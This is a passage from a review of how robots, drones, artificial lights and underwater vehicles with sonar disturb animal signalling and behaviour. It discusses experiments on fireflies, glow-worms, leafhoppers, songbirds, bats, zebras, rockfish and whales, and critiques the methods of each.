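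The other 15 males served as a control group, making the same number of attempts in the dark. Two-thirds of them still reached the LED on their sixth attempt, so the decline in the 29 males' performance was not mainly due to losing interest after several attempts in a row. When the researchers turned off the white light for the last attempt, the 29 males did about as well as the control group.

Males under white light also spent longer at the start of the maze and kept their heads tucked under the shield that covers them. So the light appears to do more than reduce the contrast between the LED and its background. A male that hides his eyes from a lamp misses signals he could otherwise see, an effect that isn't clearly either masking or distraction.

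*Artificial light impacts the mate success of female fireflies* describes an experiment in which flying male *Photinus greeni* fireflies could choose between two LEDs that answered their flashes identically. A lamp lit the ground around one LED to 5 lux. Of 29 males, 28 approached the LED in the dark. Because the males had a choice, the test doesn't show that they would ignore a lit female if she were the only one answering.

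The same researchers left pairs of another species, *Photinus obscurellus*, together overnight in a small arena. Ten of 22 pairs mated in natural twilight and eight of 14 at 3 lux, but none of 20 did at 30 lux. Some males under the brighter lamp walked over a female without trying to mate, so they hadn't failed to find one. The researchers suggest the fireflies treated the light as daytime.

In the outdoor test of this species described earlier, 5 lux cut males' flashing to 64% of the rate in the dark and females' replies to 35%, and roughly halved the share of pairs that mated. It's unclear why 5 lux mattered in the meadow when 3 lux had made no difference in the arena. In the meadow, males had to find females among plants, which is difficult when the females stop answering. Some females were also very close to the lamp and received more than 5 lux. The change in light may also have been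 too sudden, because the lamp in the arena came on around sunset, whereas the one in the meadow came on after the animals' eyes had adapted to the dark. If so, a robot arriving with its lamp on could do more harm than a street lamp of the same brightness that has been on since dusk.

Researchers released marked females of two other firefly species at different distances from permanent security lights and found no effect of light on how many mated. Both species normally court at twilight, so they may tolerate more light. But the researchers saw only 26% of the females again the next evening at the bright sites, compared with 51% at the dark ones. The missing females may have hidden or flown away, and nobody knows whether they mated.

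In *Blinded by the Light*, Van den Broeck, De Cock and colleagues (2021) checked female glow-worms daily and assumed that those that had stopped glowing had mated. In dark places, females typically stopped after one night. Near street lamps, some glowed for up to 15 nights, a delay that matters because most adults don't live that long. The study was observational, so lit and dark places may have differed in other ways, but its results agree with the experiments.

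### The colour of the light

Changing a lamp's colour looks like an easy way to reduce the harm, and one experiment supports it. For *The color of artificial light affects mate attraction in the common glow-worm* (2023), Kivelä, Elgert and colleagues put traps with green LEDs along an unlit forest road in Finland. They lit each trap from above with 5 to 8 lux of blue, white, yellow or red light, or left it dark, and caught 624 males in 299 trials over 20 nights. Based on their statistical model, blue light reduced the catch by about 75% and white light by about 85%. Yellow and red light had no significant effect.

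Fitting robots with amber or red lamps, as this suggests, could attract male glow-worms. In a later experiment, Kivelä, Elgert and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the light pollution problem via spectral adjustment*, released males one at a time in the middle of a box with a light at one end. The males moved away from white light and towards yellow and red, possibly because these colours resemble a female's glow. White light keeps males from reaching females, but replacing it with amber may mislead them into courting the lamp. The males could not see the lamp from most of the box, so even scattered light seems to attract them.

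Firefly species also respond differently to the colour of light. Owens and colleagues found that amber light at 597 nanometres, unlike blue or green, had no effect on the flashes of *Aquatica ficta*, probably because this species can't see it. In *Narrow‐spectrum artificial light silences female fireflies*, Owens and Lewis (2021) exposed courting pairs of *Photinus obscurellus* to five colours at two intensities. Every combination suppressed courtship, and bright amber had the greatest effect. They suggest that light disrupts courtship most when its spectrum overlaps most with the firefly's own flashes, which is the visual equivalent of noise in the same frequency band as a call.

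Intensity can also outweigh colour. *The impact of artificial light at night on nocturnal insects*, a review, describes an experiment under yellowish sodium street lamps in which male glow-worms preferred LEDs in the dark gaps between the lamps to LEDs directly beneath them. The light beneath the lamps was 46 to 64 lux, several times brighter than the yellow light in the Finnish traps. A robot's designer can therefore choose a colour to suit a particular species and site, but no single colour is safe everywhere, so dimming, shielding or switching off the lamp is a better default.

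### Moving backgrounds and shiny surfaces

For signals that depend on movement, the closest parallel to the fairy-wren experiment is Fleishman's work with lizards and a moving bead. Rocking plants hid the bead from the lizards only when it moved much as the plants did. But a bead is much simpler than a displaying lizard, and turning to look at it is only the first step in communication. The experiments don't show whether a female would fail to respond to a real male displaying in front of moving leaves.

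An engineer could at least check whether a drone creates the conditions for this kind of masking. A camera on the ground can record how fast and how regularly leaves move under a hovering drone, and these measurements can be compared with the same measurements of a lizard's display. Leaf movement in natural wind provides the baseline, since the drone might add little on a breezy day.

Even a stationary object can mislead animals by reflecting light. Smooth water reflects horizontally polarised light, whose waves vibrate mostly in one plane, and mayflies use this light to find water. Dark, glossy surfaces polarise light in the same way, so mayflies sometimes lay their eggs on asphalt, car paint or black plastic sheeting, where the eggs dry out and die. The reflection from water is a cue and not a signal, so these surfaces mislead mayflies but do not disrupt their communication. A robot with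 a glossy black shell or a solar panel could have the same effect beside a stream at dusk. A pale, matt finish would polarise the light much less.

### Vibrations that stop leafhoppers mating

Leafhoppers are small sap-sucking insects. In many species, a courting male vibrates his abdomen, and the vibration travels through leaves and stems to any female on the same plant. A receptive female answers with her own vibrations, and the two keep up a duet while he walks towards her. Rival males can break up a duet with a disruptive signal.

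Researchers have used vibration against the American grapevine leafhopper, *Scaphoideus titanus*, a vineyard pest. *Potential use of vibrational playbacks for management of pear psylla* reports that playing the male rivalry signal in vineyards reduced male calls and duets. These are direct measures of signalling, which are rare in research on sensory pollution. Growers could reach many vines at once by attaching an electromagnetic shaker to the wires that support them. *Review of Ecologically-Based Pest Management in California Vineyards* describes this approach as still in development for leafhoppers there.

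In *Exploitation of Insect Vibrational Signals Reveals a New Method of Pest Management*, researchers left pairs of leafhoppers overnight on vines in a working vineyard and vibrated some of the vines. Significantly more females remained unmated on the vibrated vines. Distance from the vibration source made no significant difference, even for the farthest vine, 9.4 metres away. A few females on the more distant vines did mate. The researchers think their mates landed on the right leaf by chance, since males often call, fly to a new spot and call again.

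This is strong evidence that a machine can block a communication channel and prevent breeding. The disruptive vibrations in the vines were only about as strong as a male's natural call. But the researchers had chosen a signal that leafhoppers themselves use to disrupt courtship, and they sent it straight into the plants for as long as the insects were there. A robot would do this only by accident. If it drove between the rows and brushed against vines or wires, its vibrations would have a different rhythm and last only a short time at each vine. The risk is greater for a machine that stays attached to the trellis with its motor running. Comparing the frequency and strength of its vibrations with those of a leafhopper's call would be an easy first check.

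### From loudspeakers and lamps to robots

These experiments mostly used stimuli that stayed in one place and lasted for minutes or hours. A moving robot exposes any one animal for much less time. Suppose that a drone passes directly over a bird at height h and speed v. Under spherical spreading, its noise stays within x decibels of the peak for

t = (2h/v) √(10^(x/10) − 1).

A drone flying at 48 metres and 10 metres per second stays within 6 dB of its peak noise for about 17 seconds. If it is loud enough to mask alarms only during that time, ten passes an hour could mask about 5% of alarms, and 100 passes almost half. In the phantom road experiment, the sound of passing vehicles filled about 60% of every minute, with recorded road noise in the gaps. Its results therefore apply better to a busy delivery route than to an occasional survey flight.

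The same reasoning applies to light, except that light from a small lamp weakens with the square of the distance. A lamp that gives 5 lux at 10 metres gives 20 lux at 5 metres and 125 lux at 2 metres, so a robot driving past a glow-worm could expose it to most of the intensities that Moubarak and colleagues tested within a few seconds. The males in their study recovered soon after the light went off, which suggests that a single pass would do little harm. Repeated passes during the short period each night when a species courts would do more harm.

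This arithmetic does not account for learning, which can change an animal's response in a direction that is hard to predict. *Causes and consequences of intraspecific variation in animal responses to anthropogenic noise*, a review, found that repeated exposure significantly altered the response to noise in 81% of the studies that tested it. *Experience modulates an insect's response to anthropogenic noise* describes an experiment on 22 wild male insects living between 7 metres and 1.4 kilometres from a road. Their responses to recordings of cars depended on how much traffic noise they had already experienced. A trial on animals that have never encountered a robot may therefore wrongly predict how they will respond after a year of daily deliveries.

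The same review found that a second source of stress altered the effect of noise in only 25% of the studies that tested for this. This gives modest support for estimating the combined effect of a robot's noise and light by adding their separate effects. However, few studies have tested for such interactions, and the tawny owl results show that adding the effects can give the wrong answer.

Much of the evidence also comes from a narrow range of animals and machines. According to *What is the evidence for the impacts of airborne anthropogenic noise*, a survey of published research, 64% of studies concern birds and 43% concern transport noise. Transport noise is mostly low-pitched, and animals near roads hear it every day. A drone's noise comes from above and often rises and falls with the wind and the load on its motors, and animals can also see the drone moving. A loudspeaker can reproduce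 the sound, but researchers must fly a drone near animals to learn how they respond to the whole machine.

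## Field trials with drones near calling birds, bats and herds

Field trials with drones are harder to interpret than loudspeaker experiments, because an animal that falls silent may be reacting to the sound of the rotors, the sight of the aircraft or both. Most trials record only whether animals look up, move away or flee. A few record the animals' calls, but the drone's noise can hide calls from the researchers' microphones as well as from other animals.

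### Songbirds under a hovering drone

For *Species-Specific Responses of Bird Song Output in the Presence of Drones*, a team from Gettysburg College flew a small quadcopter over fields and hedgerows in Pennsylvania on summer mornings in 2017. At each of 30 sites, they put four synchronised recorders at the corners of a 50-metre square. They could locate a singing bird from the slight differences in when its song reached each recorder, with an average error of about 4 metres. They then moved at least 150 metres away, waited at least 14 minutes, and sent the drone to hover for three minutes at 48 metres above the centre of the square.

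The main analysis covers 184 birds of seven species. The team detected no effect on five species: the American robin, common yellowthroat, field sparrow, song sparrow and indigo bunting. By the third minute of the hover, the odds of detecting a given yellow warbler's song in a given minute had fallen by 81%. For northern cardinals, the odds were almost five times as high after the drone left as before it came.

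Odds exaggerate the change somewhat, because they divide the chance that something happens by the chance that it doesn't. Converting the team's estimates back into ordinary chances gives a fall of about 72% for the warbler and a 3.5-fold rise for the cardinal:

| Chance of detecting a typical bird's song in a given minute | Before | Hover, minute 1 | Hover, minute 2 | Hover, minute 3 | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
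| Yellow warbler | 40% | 31% | 23% | 11% | 24% |
| Northern cardinal | 10% | 14% | 14% | 14% | 35% |

The figures for cardinals come from a model that treats the drone's whole hover as one period, and the small rise during the hover could be chance. The later rise is statistically clear, but with only 24 cardinals, the true increase in the odds could be anywhere from two-fold to 12-fold.

The warblers that the recorders still picked up sang about as many songs per minute as before. The drop therefore came from birds that either fell silent or flew away.

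Cardinals also give a short "tik" call for contact or alarm. The average rate rose from 3.2 calls a minute to 6.0 around the time of the flight, then fell to 2.6 in the last two minutes. The rise began about when the drone became audible on the recordings. The researchers interpreted the extra calling and singing as signs of agitation. If the extra calls were alarms, the drone was triggering false alarms, but the researchers did not test how other birds responded to the calls.

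The pitch of a species' song did not predict whether it reacted to the drone. Cardinals and robins both sing mostly between 2 and 4 kilohertz, yet only the cardinals changed their behaviour. Yellow warblers also reacted, but three species that sing in the same band, from 4 to 8 kilohertz, showed no effect. This counts against the idea that birds change their singing only because noise overlaps it. The drone was also fairly quiet, at an estimated 36 dB directly below it, and the researchers cite a review in which noise typically affected birds above 45 dB. Fear of something overhead could explain both reactions, though the trial did not test this.

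The trial measured only the birds making the sounds, so the five unaffected species may still have been harder for other birds to hear. Some species also had small samples, with 13 yellowthroats and 14 indigo buntings, so the team could have missed a moderate effect. There were no comparison sites without a drone flight, so it is hard to rule out that the cardinals sang more towards the end partly because they were still recovering from the disturbance when people set up the recorders.

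### When the drone hides calls from the microphone

Rotor noise can mask birdsong and make birds seem to sing less when they are singing as much as ever. The Gettysburg recordings show signs of this. While the drone hovered, the recorders detected fewer singing birds, and most of the drop was among birds more than 50 metres from the centre of the square. The drone should have disturbed these more distant birds less, but their songs were fainter at the recorders and so easier to mask.

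The team dealt with this by analysing only birds within 50 metres. They also left out the minutes when the drone approached and departed. The 50-metre limit reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the team needed a clear trace of each song on all four recorders, and a bird 50 metres from the centre can be 85 metres from the farthest recorder.

Even so, microphone masking probably does not explain the two reactions. A drone hovering at a fixed height should make roughly constant noise, but warbler detections kept falling during the hover and were still low after the drone had left. Masking would also have reduced the number of cardinal calls on the recordings, but that number rose.

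Researchers in western Quebec detected 78% fewer bat passes when a drone was flying overhead. In July 2019 and 2020, they recorded bats for five minutes without a drone, five minutes with a 1.3-kilogram quadcopter circling 5 to 10 metres overhead, and another five without it. They detected 0.23 passes a minute with the drone and 1.03 without. Detections recovered once the drone had left. In 2020 the team also recorded at control sites more than a kilometre away, where activity did not change significantly.

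The researchers attached one recorder to the drone, behind a layer of acoustic foam. To measure how much the rotors reduced its detection range, they played a 40-kilohertz tone from a loudspeaker. The recorder picked up the tone from up to 28 metres away in quiet conditions, but from only about 15 metres with the drone running. The researchers considered this loss too small to explain the missing bats.

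That argument is weaker than it looks, because the number of bats within reach depends on the volume of air the recorder covers. If the range shrinks from 28 to 15 metres in every direction, the volume shrinks to

(15/28)³ ≈ 0.15

of what it was. With bats spread evenly through the air, masking alone could then remove about 85% of the passes, more than the drop the researchers observed. They based their own comparison on a quiet range of 20 metres, the distance at which the tone began to weaken clearly. That still gives a loss of 58%.

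A second recorder on the ground was several metres from the rotors, so masking should have affected it less, but it did not detect significantly more bats than the recorder on the drone. Only 15 of the surveys included this second recorder. The drone probably drove bats away, but the 78% figure may overstate how many.

The drone's ultrasonic noise was concentrated around 40.5 kilohertz, close to the average pitch of *Myotis* bats' calls. Detections of these bats fell more than those of big brown and silver-haired bats, which call at about 32 kilohertz. This difference doesn't show whether the drone disturbed the bats or only kept the recorder from detecting them, because noise at 40 kilohertz would both interfere with a *Myotis* bat's echoes and hide its calls from the recorder.

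Hanging microphones on a long cable can keep a drone's noise from masking bat calls in recordings. In *Drone exploration of bat echolocation* (2022), Jespersen, Docherty and colleagues hung an array of microphones 30 metres below a drone. At that distance, the drone's noise at 20 kilohertz and above was fainter than the recording system's background hiss. Bats of four species came within a metre of the microphones and made feeding buzzes. This shows that some bats will hunt 30 metres below a drone, but not how many others stayed away.

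### A drone built to drive bats away

Wind turbines kill more than 240,000 bats a year in Germany, as Roswag, Roswag and colleagues report in *Advancing bat monitoring* (2025). Slowing or stopping the blades when bats are active saves many of them but reduces electricity output. In *Drone-mounted audio-visual deterrence of bats*, Werber, Hareli and colleagues (2023) tested a quadcopter as an alternative. It carried flashing white lamps and four loudspeakers that played sound sweeping between 15 and 80 kilohertz at about 100 dB.

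Over two weeks in northern Israel, researchers flew a drone back and forth along a 200-metre line at a height of 100 metres. They counted bats below it with lidar, which detects objects with laser pulses, and above it with radar. Neither method relies on sound, so the drone's noise could not mask the bats as it could in microphone recordings. Radar can't reliably tell bats from birds, but the researchers chose a season when few birds fly there at night.

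| Activity per minute | Baseline | During flight | After flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the drone (lidar detections) | 1.11 | 0.76 | 1.29 |
| 100 to 400 metres up (radar traffic rate) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.49 |

Bat activity below the drone was 32% lower during flights than in the lidar baseline, the period just before each flight. That difference could be chance, but activity was also about 41% lower during flights than after them, which was statistically significant. This supports the view that bats avoid a loud, bright drone and that the Quebec result was not entirely a recording problem.

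Werber and colleagues also concluded that bats escaped by flying higher, because the radar found more activity during drone flights than afterwards. The result is very different when flights are compared with the radar baseline, taken from three nights before the experiment and three after it. In the layer just above the drone, bats were about as active during flights as on the baseline nights, and their activity was low after the drone landed. Across all heights from 100 to 800 metres, activity during flights was 27% below the baseline. These figures fit an overall decline better than a move upwards.

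The team never flew the drone with the lamps and speakers off, so it's unclear how much these added to the effect of an ordinary drone. The trial took place away from turbines and did not measure deaths. Werber and colleagues declare that the work may lead to products for a company in which the device's designer has an interest.

A proposed fleet of autonomous drones would fly preset routes, each covering one to three turbines, and deliberately disturb bats to save their lives. Social calling in the same airspace would presumably stop too, but the trial didn't measure it. Microphones 400 metres away recorded no change in activity, which suggests the effect of a single drone is local.

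### Zebras under one drone and two

Studies of large mammals usually measure only disturbance. In their 2026 trial at Ol Pejeta Conservancy in Kenya, Afridi and colleagues made 13 flights over groups of plains zebras, some mixed with gazelles or giraffes. Eight flights used one drone, at heights from 30 to 75 metres. The other five used two drones, one directly overhead and the other on a curved path 10 metres lower. The drones hovered over the animals for up to a minute.

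An observer scored each group from 0 to 5. A score of 0 meant undisturbed and 1 meant brief glances. Sustained vigilance scored 2, walking away 3, a coordinated retreat 4 and panicked flight 5. The score reflected the strongest reaction that more than half the group kept up. Flights with one drone scored between 0 and 3, with an average of 1.25, and flights with two scored between 3 and 5, with an average of 3.9. (The averages come from the scores for individual flights, because the paper's text and summary table disagree slightly.)

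The gap is large, but the number of drones is not the only possible cause:

- The researchers flew one drone over two groups of zebras and two drones over two other groups, so the groups may simply have differed in nervousness.
- Flights with two drones lasted about six minutes instead of three, and the lowest drone flew at 20 metres instead of 30.
- Two drones make more noise, but they also put two moving objects in the sky.
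- The heights came in a fixed order with only a short pause between flights, so animals may have still been alert from the last flight or already used to the drone.

The paper gives a 95% interval of 2.1 to 3.7 points for the difference between one drone and two, but this is calculated as if the 13 flights were independent tests. The real uncertainty is greater because there were only four groups, and repeated flights over the same group are not independent. The researchers call the results preliminary.

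The noise measurements have a similar limitation. The team set up calibrated microphones on the same savannah after the animal trials and flew the drones over them separately, which avoided disturbing the zebras with equipment. The recordings therefore measure the noise of that type of flight, not the sound that reached a particular herd.

The study suggests how one animal's reaction can spread. In one flight, gazelles fled and the zebras then panicked, and in two others a single zebra's panic set off the herd. A fleeing neighbour is a cue of danger, so if drones often made gazelles run, that cue would become less reliable for the zebras. No one recorded the zebras' calls, so the study provides no direct evidence about signalling.

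The paper also reports stronger reactions in groups that included gazelles, but its flight-by-flight results give this little support. Reactions scored 1 and 4 on the two flights over groups with gazelles, and ranged from 0 to 5 on flights over zebras alone.

### How height, speed and species change the reaction

*Impact of Drone Disturbances on Wildlife* (Afridi, Laporte-Devylder and colleagues, 2025), a literature review, found that animals generally react more to drones that fly lower and closer. Among 11 seabird species on the Crozet Islands, only one species reacted to a drone at 50 metres, but most showed signs of stress at 10 metres. Grey kangaroos often looked up at drones but rarely fled unless one came down to 30 metres or lower.

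Even in the same place, species differ widely in how close a drone can come before they react. On one Antarctic island, Adélie penguins reacted to a drone at 50 metres and gentoo penguins at 30. Species also differ in flight initiation distance, the distance at which an animal begins to flee. *Best practice guidance for recreational and professional drones* (2025), a study of colonial waterbirds, found that great cormorants and Eurasian spoonbills let a drone come within about 5 metres before fleeing.

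The direction of approach also affects how animals react, perhaps because a descending drone resembles a diving bird of prey. African herbivores reacted less often to drones that approached horizontally than to ones that descended on them, and waterfowl tolerated a drone only 4 metres away as long as it didn't come from directly above.

Evidence on speed is less consistent. The review generally recommends flying slower than 5 metres per second, and African elephants reacted more to faster drones. But the review also cites work in which flying at 20 to 25 kilometres per hour (about 6 to 7 metres per second) minimised disturbance because the drone had passed before the animals became fully aware of it. A drone flying at half the speed also masks calls for twice as long.

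The same animals can react differently at different times of year. Harbour seals became agitated when a drone was 80 metres away before the breeding season, but 150 metres away while they were moulting. Prairie chickens are particularly sensitive to drones when they gather to court, perhaps because displaying leaves them exposed to hawks. This matters more for signalling than most of the results in the review, because a machine that frightens birds off a courtship ground for a few minutes each morning could disrupt mating without masking their calls.

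An animal that stays still may still be under stress. Black bears' heart rates rose when a drone flew over, although most of the bears barely moved. Koalas, by contrast, looked around more when a drone flew over but showed no significant change in heart rate or breathing.

These comparisons come from studies with different drones, flight paths and definitions of a reaction. Fuller Lab's *Droning on about birds* describes a review of nearly 200 studies, covering more than 300 bird species, and reports that their methods were highly inconsistent. Some researchers measured the distance at which birds took flight, while others used vague behavioural scores. The evidence that flying higher usually disturbs animals less is much stronger than the evidence for any particular height.

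### Whether animals get used to drones

Habituation is a decline in an animal's response to a repeated stimulus that proves harmless. Afridi and colleagues cite a study of African hoofed mammals in which the probability of a reaction fell by about 20% with each pass. If that decline continued, the animals would be about a third as likely to react after five more passes.

Nesting tree swallows also seem to adapt quickly. In *Short-term exposure to unmanned aerial vehicles does not alter stress responses*, researchers made four six-minute drone flights near nest boxes over 10 days. The birds were wary of both the drone and a control object at first, but less so in later trials. The drone affected their condition, stress and breeding success little or no more than the object did. But the birds spent slightly less time at their boxes during flights, which could matter if flights were longer or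 more frequent.

Bats have shown less sign of getting used to drones. Roswag and colleagues hovered a drone above a bat detector for 15 minutes at a time and found no meaningful recovery in activity. Pipistrelle activity showed a statistically significant but tiny increase over the 15 minutes. Werber and colleagues found no weakening of their deterrent's effect over two weeks, perhaps because its lamps, sounds and position kept changing.

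At Gettysburg, by contrast, fewer warblers sang with each minute the drone hovered. One long visit may therefore do more harm than several short ones, even in a species that would eventually get used to the drone. The researchers flew over each site only once, so they did not measure the effect of repeated visits. Animals can also learn that a drone's sound means danger, as the green monkeys apparently did.

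Drone noise would still mask calls after animals became habituated to the drone. Habituated animals may stay where the noise is loudest, so researchers who counted only fleeing animals would mistake habituation for an improvement.

### Whether quieter drones would solve the problem

The Gettysburg researchers hope that quieter drones will greatly reduce the effects they found, and note that redesigned propellers on newer models reportedly cut the noise by 4 dB. That would reduce masking but not eliminate it. In the earlier worked example, where a drone cut a song's range from 100 metres to 50, a drone 4 dB quieter would still cut it to about 68 metres.

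Roswag and colleagues tested a much larger reduction in noise. At three lakeside and riverside sites near Stuttgart, they compared a 5-kilogram drone with six propellers, which produced 79 dB while hovering, with a helium-filled craft that produced 62 dB. Each hovered 18 metres above a bat detector. The louder drone significantly reduced recorded activity in all three groups of bats. The helium craft had no significant effect, even though it was 3.6 metres long and lit from inside. This suggests that noise disturbs bats more than aircraft size does.

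But a quieter craft also drowns out fewer calls at the detector, so part of the difference may come from how many calls were recorded, not how many bats were there. The researchers sorted the recordings by hand because software tends to pick out the loudest sound, which was often the drone, but they still had trouble identifying noctules and other bats that call below 25 kilohertz. Pipistrelles call at about 45 kilohertz, so the result for them is easier to trust, and their decline was the smallest of the three. The helium craft's glow may also have attracted some bats and made up for others that left.

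Smaller drones also cause less disturbance, at least when they are quieter. Roswag and colleagues describe a North American trial in which two drones weighing 907 and 1,380 grams reduced recorded bat activity, but one weighing 249 grams had no detectable effect. Turning the drones' lights on or off made no significant difference. Movement may still matter with very small drones. Dobie, Bird and Elliott (2025), in *Acoustic monitoring with miniature drones shows reduced Myotis bat occurrence with altitude*, recorded fewer *Myotis* bats when the drone was moving and recommend hovering for surveys.

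Quieter rotors will help less with animals that react to the sight of a drone. The 2025 review by Afridi and colleagues describes waterfowl that reacted most to drones with wings shaped like a bird of prey's. It also cites a study of swift colonies in which more than 60% of the birds temporarily left when a drone came within 40 metres, which its researchers attributed to the drone's appearance. Noise alone can disturb other species. In playback experiments in South Africa, giraffes reacted more strongly to drone noise than to a natural control sound. Even for these species, operators could lose the benefit of a quieter drone if they fly it closer because it makes less noise.

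The quietest craft also have practical limits. A 249-gram drone can carry very little, and the helium craft can handle winds of only about 2 metres per second, while the heavier drone can handle 15. The researchers chose large propellers for the heavier drone, hoping that slower, lower-pitched rotors would not disturb bats, but its weight kept it loud.

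## Field trials with underwater vehicles and their sonar

Underwater vehicles make noise with their motors, propellers and thrusters whenever they move, and much of it is low enough in pitch for fish to hear. They also send out pings, short pulses of sound used to navigate, map the seabed and communicate with a ship. Most pings are too high-pitched for fish but well within the hearing range of whales and dolphins, so a vehicle can be loud to a whale even if fish barely hear it.

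### Two survey vehicles over a rockfish bank

Fisheries scientists use underwater vehicles to count fish that live in rocky places. In *Acoustic influence of underwater mobile survey vehicles on the soundscape*, Stimpert, Madrigal and colleagues (2019) measured how much noise these vehicles add. In October 2016 they placed a recorder 120 metres down on a bank off southern California and ran an AUV called SeaBED and a small crewed submersible past it.

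The AUV's loudest sounds were pings at around 10 kilohertz from its modem and tracking system, about every 20 seconds. They raised the sound level between 500 hertz and 25 kilohertz by up to 40 dB. The pings were about 20 dB fainter at 423 metres than at 29 metres, close to the 23 dB drop that spherical spreading predicts. Fish generally hear best below 2 kilohertz, and one species of rockfish hears from about 80 to 800 hertz. Most of the sound energy therefore came from instruments, at frequencies the fish were not expected to hear.

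The thrusters are a greater concern for rockfish, which make quiet calls below 800 hertz. The AUV's thrusters sometimes hummed below 300 hertz, and the submersible raised low-frequency noise by 10 to 20 dB for a minute or two as it passed. Stimpert and colleagues conclude that such noise could mask the calls but did not test this.

The AUV's thrusters measured 10 to 15 dB quieter than the submersible's, but the AUV was about 30 metres from the recorder and the submersible about 2 metres. Sound spreading alone would account for a difference of about 24 dB, so the AUV might have been no quieter at the same distance.

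Support ships also add noise. One ship raised the low-frequency noise level from 99 dB to as much as 121 dB while holding position above the submersible. By the range formula, a 22 dB rise reduces a call's range to 8% of what it was. The real loss may be smaller, because the rockfish's hearing may already limit the range in quiet water. An AUV that can work without a ship nearby would avoid this noise.

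### Tones from a motor's electronics

*A Methodology for Characterizing Underwater Radiated Noise from Submerged Electric Vehicles* (Shipton, Boag and Diamant, 2026) reports more precise noise measurements of an A18D AUV, made in January 2026 in shallow water off Haifa, Israel. The vehicle's noise consisted mainly of separate tones, with harmonics up to 105 kilohertz. Three of the four main tones matched the rates at which the electronics adjust the motor's speed, adjust its current and switch its power on and off. The cause of the lowest tone is uncertain.

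The team compared two passes about 10 metres from a hydrophone (an underwater microphone), one at 2.8 metres per second and the other at 1.8:

| Tone | Change at the lower speed |
|---|---|
| About 1 kHz | −14 dB |
| 5.6 kHz | −8 to −11 dB |
| 11.1 kHz | No clear change |
| 22.2 kHz | No clear change |

Slowing down should therefore help fish more than toothed whales, which hear sounds from a few kilohertz to over 100 kilohertz. The slower vehicle also takes about 1.6 times as long to pass. The researchers made no estimates below 200 hertz, so we can't tell from their figures whether this AUV would mask the grunts of cod.

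Some engineers have tried replacing propellers with legs. Picardi, Borrelli and colleagues (2020), in *A Minimal Metric for the Characterization of Acoustic Noise*, compared a six-legged robot that walks on the seabed with two remotely operated vehicles (ROVs), which a person steers from the surface. The legged robot's noise was lower in pitch, with 95% of its measured energy below 0.6 kilohertz, whereas the equivalent limit for the ROVs was 2.7 to 5.3 kilohertz. The legged robot also added less noise above the background level than the ROVs did.

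That second result partly reflects where the team recorded. The legged robot walked in 0.8 metres of water, where the background was already noisy, while the ROVs worked in quiet water 55 to 60 metres deep. A lower pitch also does little to help fish, because most fish sounds lie between 100 hertz and 1 kilohertz, according to *Passive Acoustic Monitoring of Noisy Coral Reefs* (2025). Picardi and colleagues found that manufacturers don't list noise in their datasheets, so buyers can't easily compare models.

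### Beaked whales and a ship's echosounder

An echosounder sends pings downwards and uses the echoes to locate fish, plankton or the seabed. Cholewiak, DeAngelis and colleagues (2017), in *Beaked whales demonstrate a marked acoustic response*, tested whether these pings affect beaked whales, which dive deep and find squid by echolocation. During surveys of the western North Atlantic in 2011 and 2013, they ran a set of echosounders on alternate days, at five frequencies from 18 to 200 kilohertz. Observers on deck looked for whales without knowing whether the echosounders were on, and the ship towed hydrophones to record the whales' clicks. Equipment failures made the 2011 recordings unusable.

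| | Sounders off | Sounders on |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered with hydrophones, 2013 | 2,443 km | 2,524 km |
| Definite acoustic detections, 2013 | 114 | 4 |
| Median length of a detection | 172 seconds | 49 seconds |
| Groups sighted, 2011 and 2013 | 156 | 100 |

Only 3% of the 118 acoustic detections came while the sounders were on. Although rotor noise can hide bat calls from researchers, the pings probably did not hide enough clicks to explain this low share. Each ping lasted about a thousandth of a second and came roughly once a second, which leaves long gaps even allowing for echoes. An analyst also examined the recordings from sounder-on days in shorter sections to avoid missing clicks.

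Sightings did not collapse in the same way. Observers saw 89 of the 156 sounders-off groups on two calm days, when whales are easier to spot. Without those days, they saw more groups with the sounders on (100) than off (67), though the groups seen with the sounders on were farther from the ship on average. The best statistical model of the sightings did not include the sounders. Many whales therefore probably stayed in the area but stopped clicking, or clicked too far away for the hydrophones to detect.

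As with bats, these clicks are for echolocation and are not signals to other animals. The experiment is strong evidence that whales respond to echosounders and suggests they may stop feeding, but it did not measure communication.

Other studies of beaked whales had different results. *The effect of two 12 kHz multibeam mapping surveys* (2020) reports that Cuvier's beaked whales kept foraging on a US Navy range off California while ships mapped the seabed. Hydrophones on the range detected more periods of group clicking per hour during and after the surveys than before. Kates Varghese, Lowell and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial Analysis of Beaked Whale Foraging*, found that the whales foraged in somewhat different places during the 2019 survey but not the 2017 one. They couldn't tell whether the sonar caused the change.

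*Navigating the unknown*, a review of threats to beaked whales, notes that the navy often uses sonar on this range. The whales there may have got used to it, or the most sensitive ones may have left. Off Guadalupe Island, Mexico, by contrast, researchers detected fewer beaked whale clicks when vessels or echosounders were audible. *Ultrasonic antifouling devices negatively impact Cuvier's beaked whales near Guadalupe Island, México* reports an even larger drop with devices that use ultrasound to keep hulls clean. Nobody switched these sources on and off experimentally, so this evidence is weaker than the Atlantic results.

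### Pilot whales with tags

For *Effects of a scientific echo sounder on the behavior*, Quick, Scott-Hayward and colleagues used suction cups to attach sensors to individual short-finned pilot whales off North Carolina in 2011. They analyzed data from nine whales, five of which they exposed to a 38-kilohertz echosounder for about an hour. The boat also drove the same pattern for about an hour with the echosounder silent, and the order of the two periods was random. This helps separate the effect of the pings from that of the boat.

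The whales changed heading more often when the sounder was on. Their heading varied an estimated 25% or so more, though the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.069). The researchers suggest that the whales were keeping track of where the sound came from.

They found no change in foraging, but the exposed whales made only two deep foraging dives while the sounder was on. That is too few to rule out a moderate effect or the near-silence that Cholewiak and colleagues found in beaked whales. The species may also differ in sensitivity. Neither experiment tested whether whales missed or misunderstood calls from other whales.

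### Applying the ship results to AUVs

An AUV can carry the same kind of sounder as a ship. In *Deep Mapping of Teuthivorous Whales and Their Prey Fields*, Benoit-Bird, Moline and Southall (2016) fitted an AUV with 38- and 120-kilohertz sounders from the same product line as those used in both whale experiments. They ran it at a depth of 550 metres in beaked whale habitat off California, with a ship following nearly the same course. A whale's ability to hear a ping does not depend on which vehicle sent it, so the ship experiments give good reason to expect that some whales will notice an AUV's sonar.

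The distance to the whale is different, however. Suppose that a beaked whale is feeding at 1,000 metres, directly below the sounder. It is 1,000 metres from a ship but only 450 metres from an AUV at a depth of 550 metres. Spreading alone makes the AUV's ping

20 log₁₀(1,000/450) ≈ 7 dB

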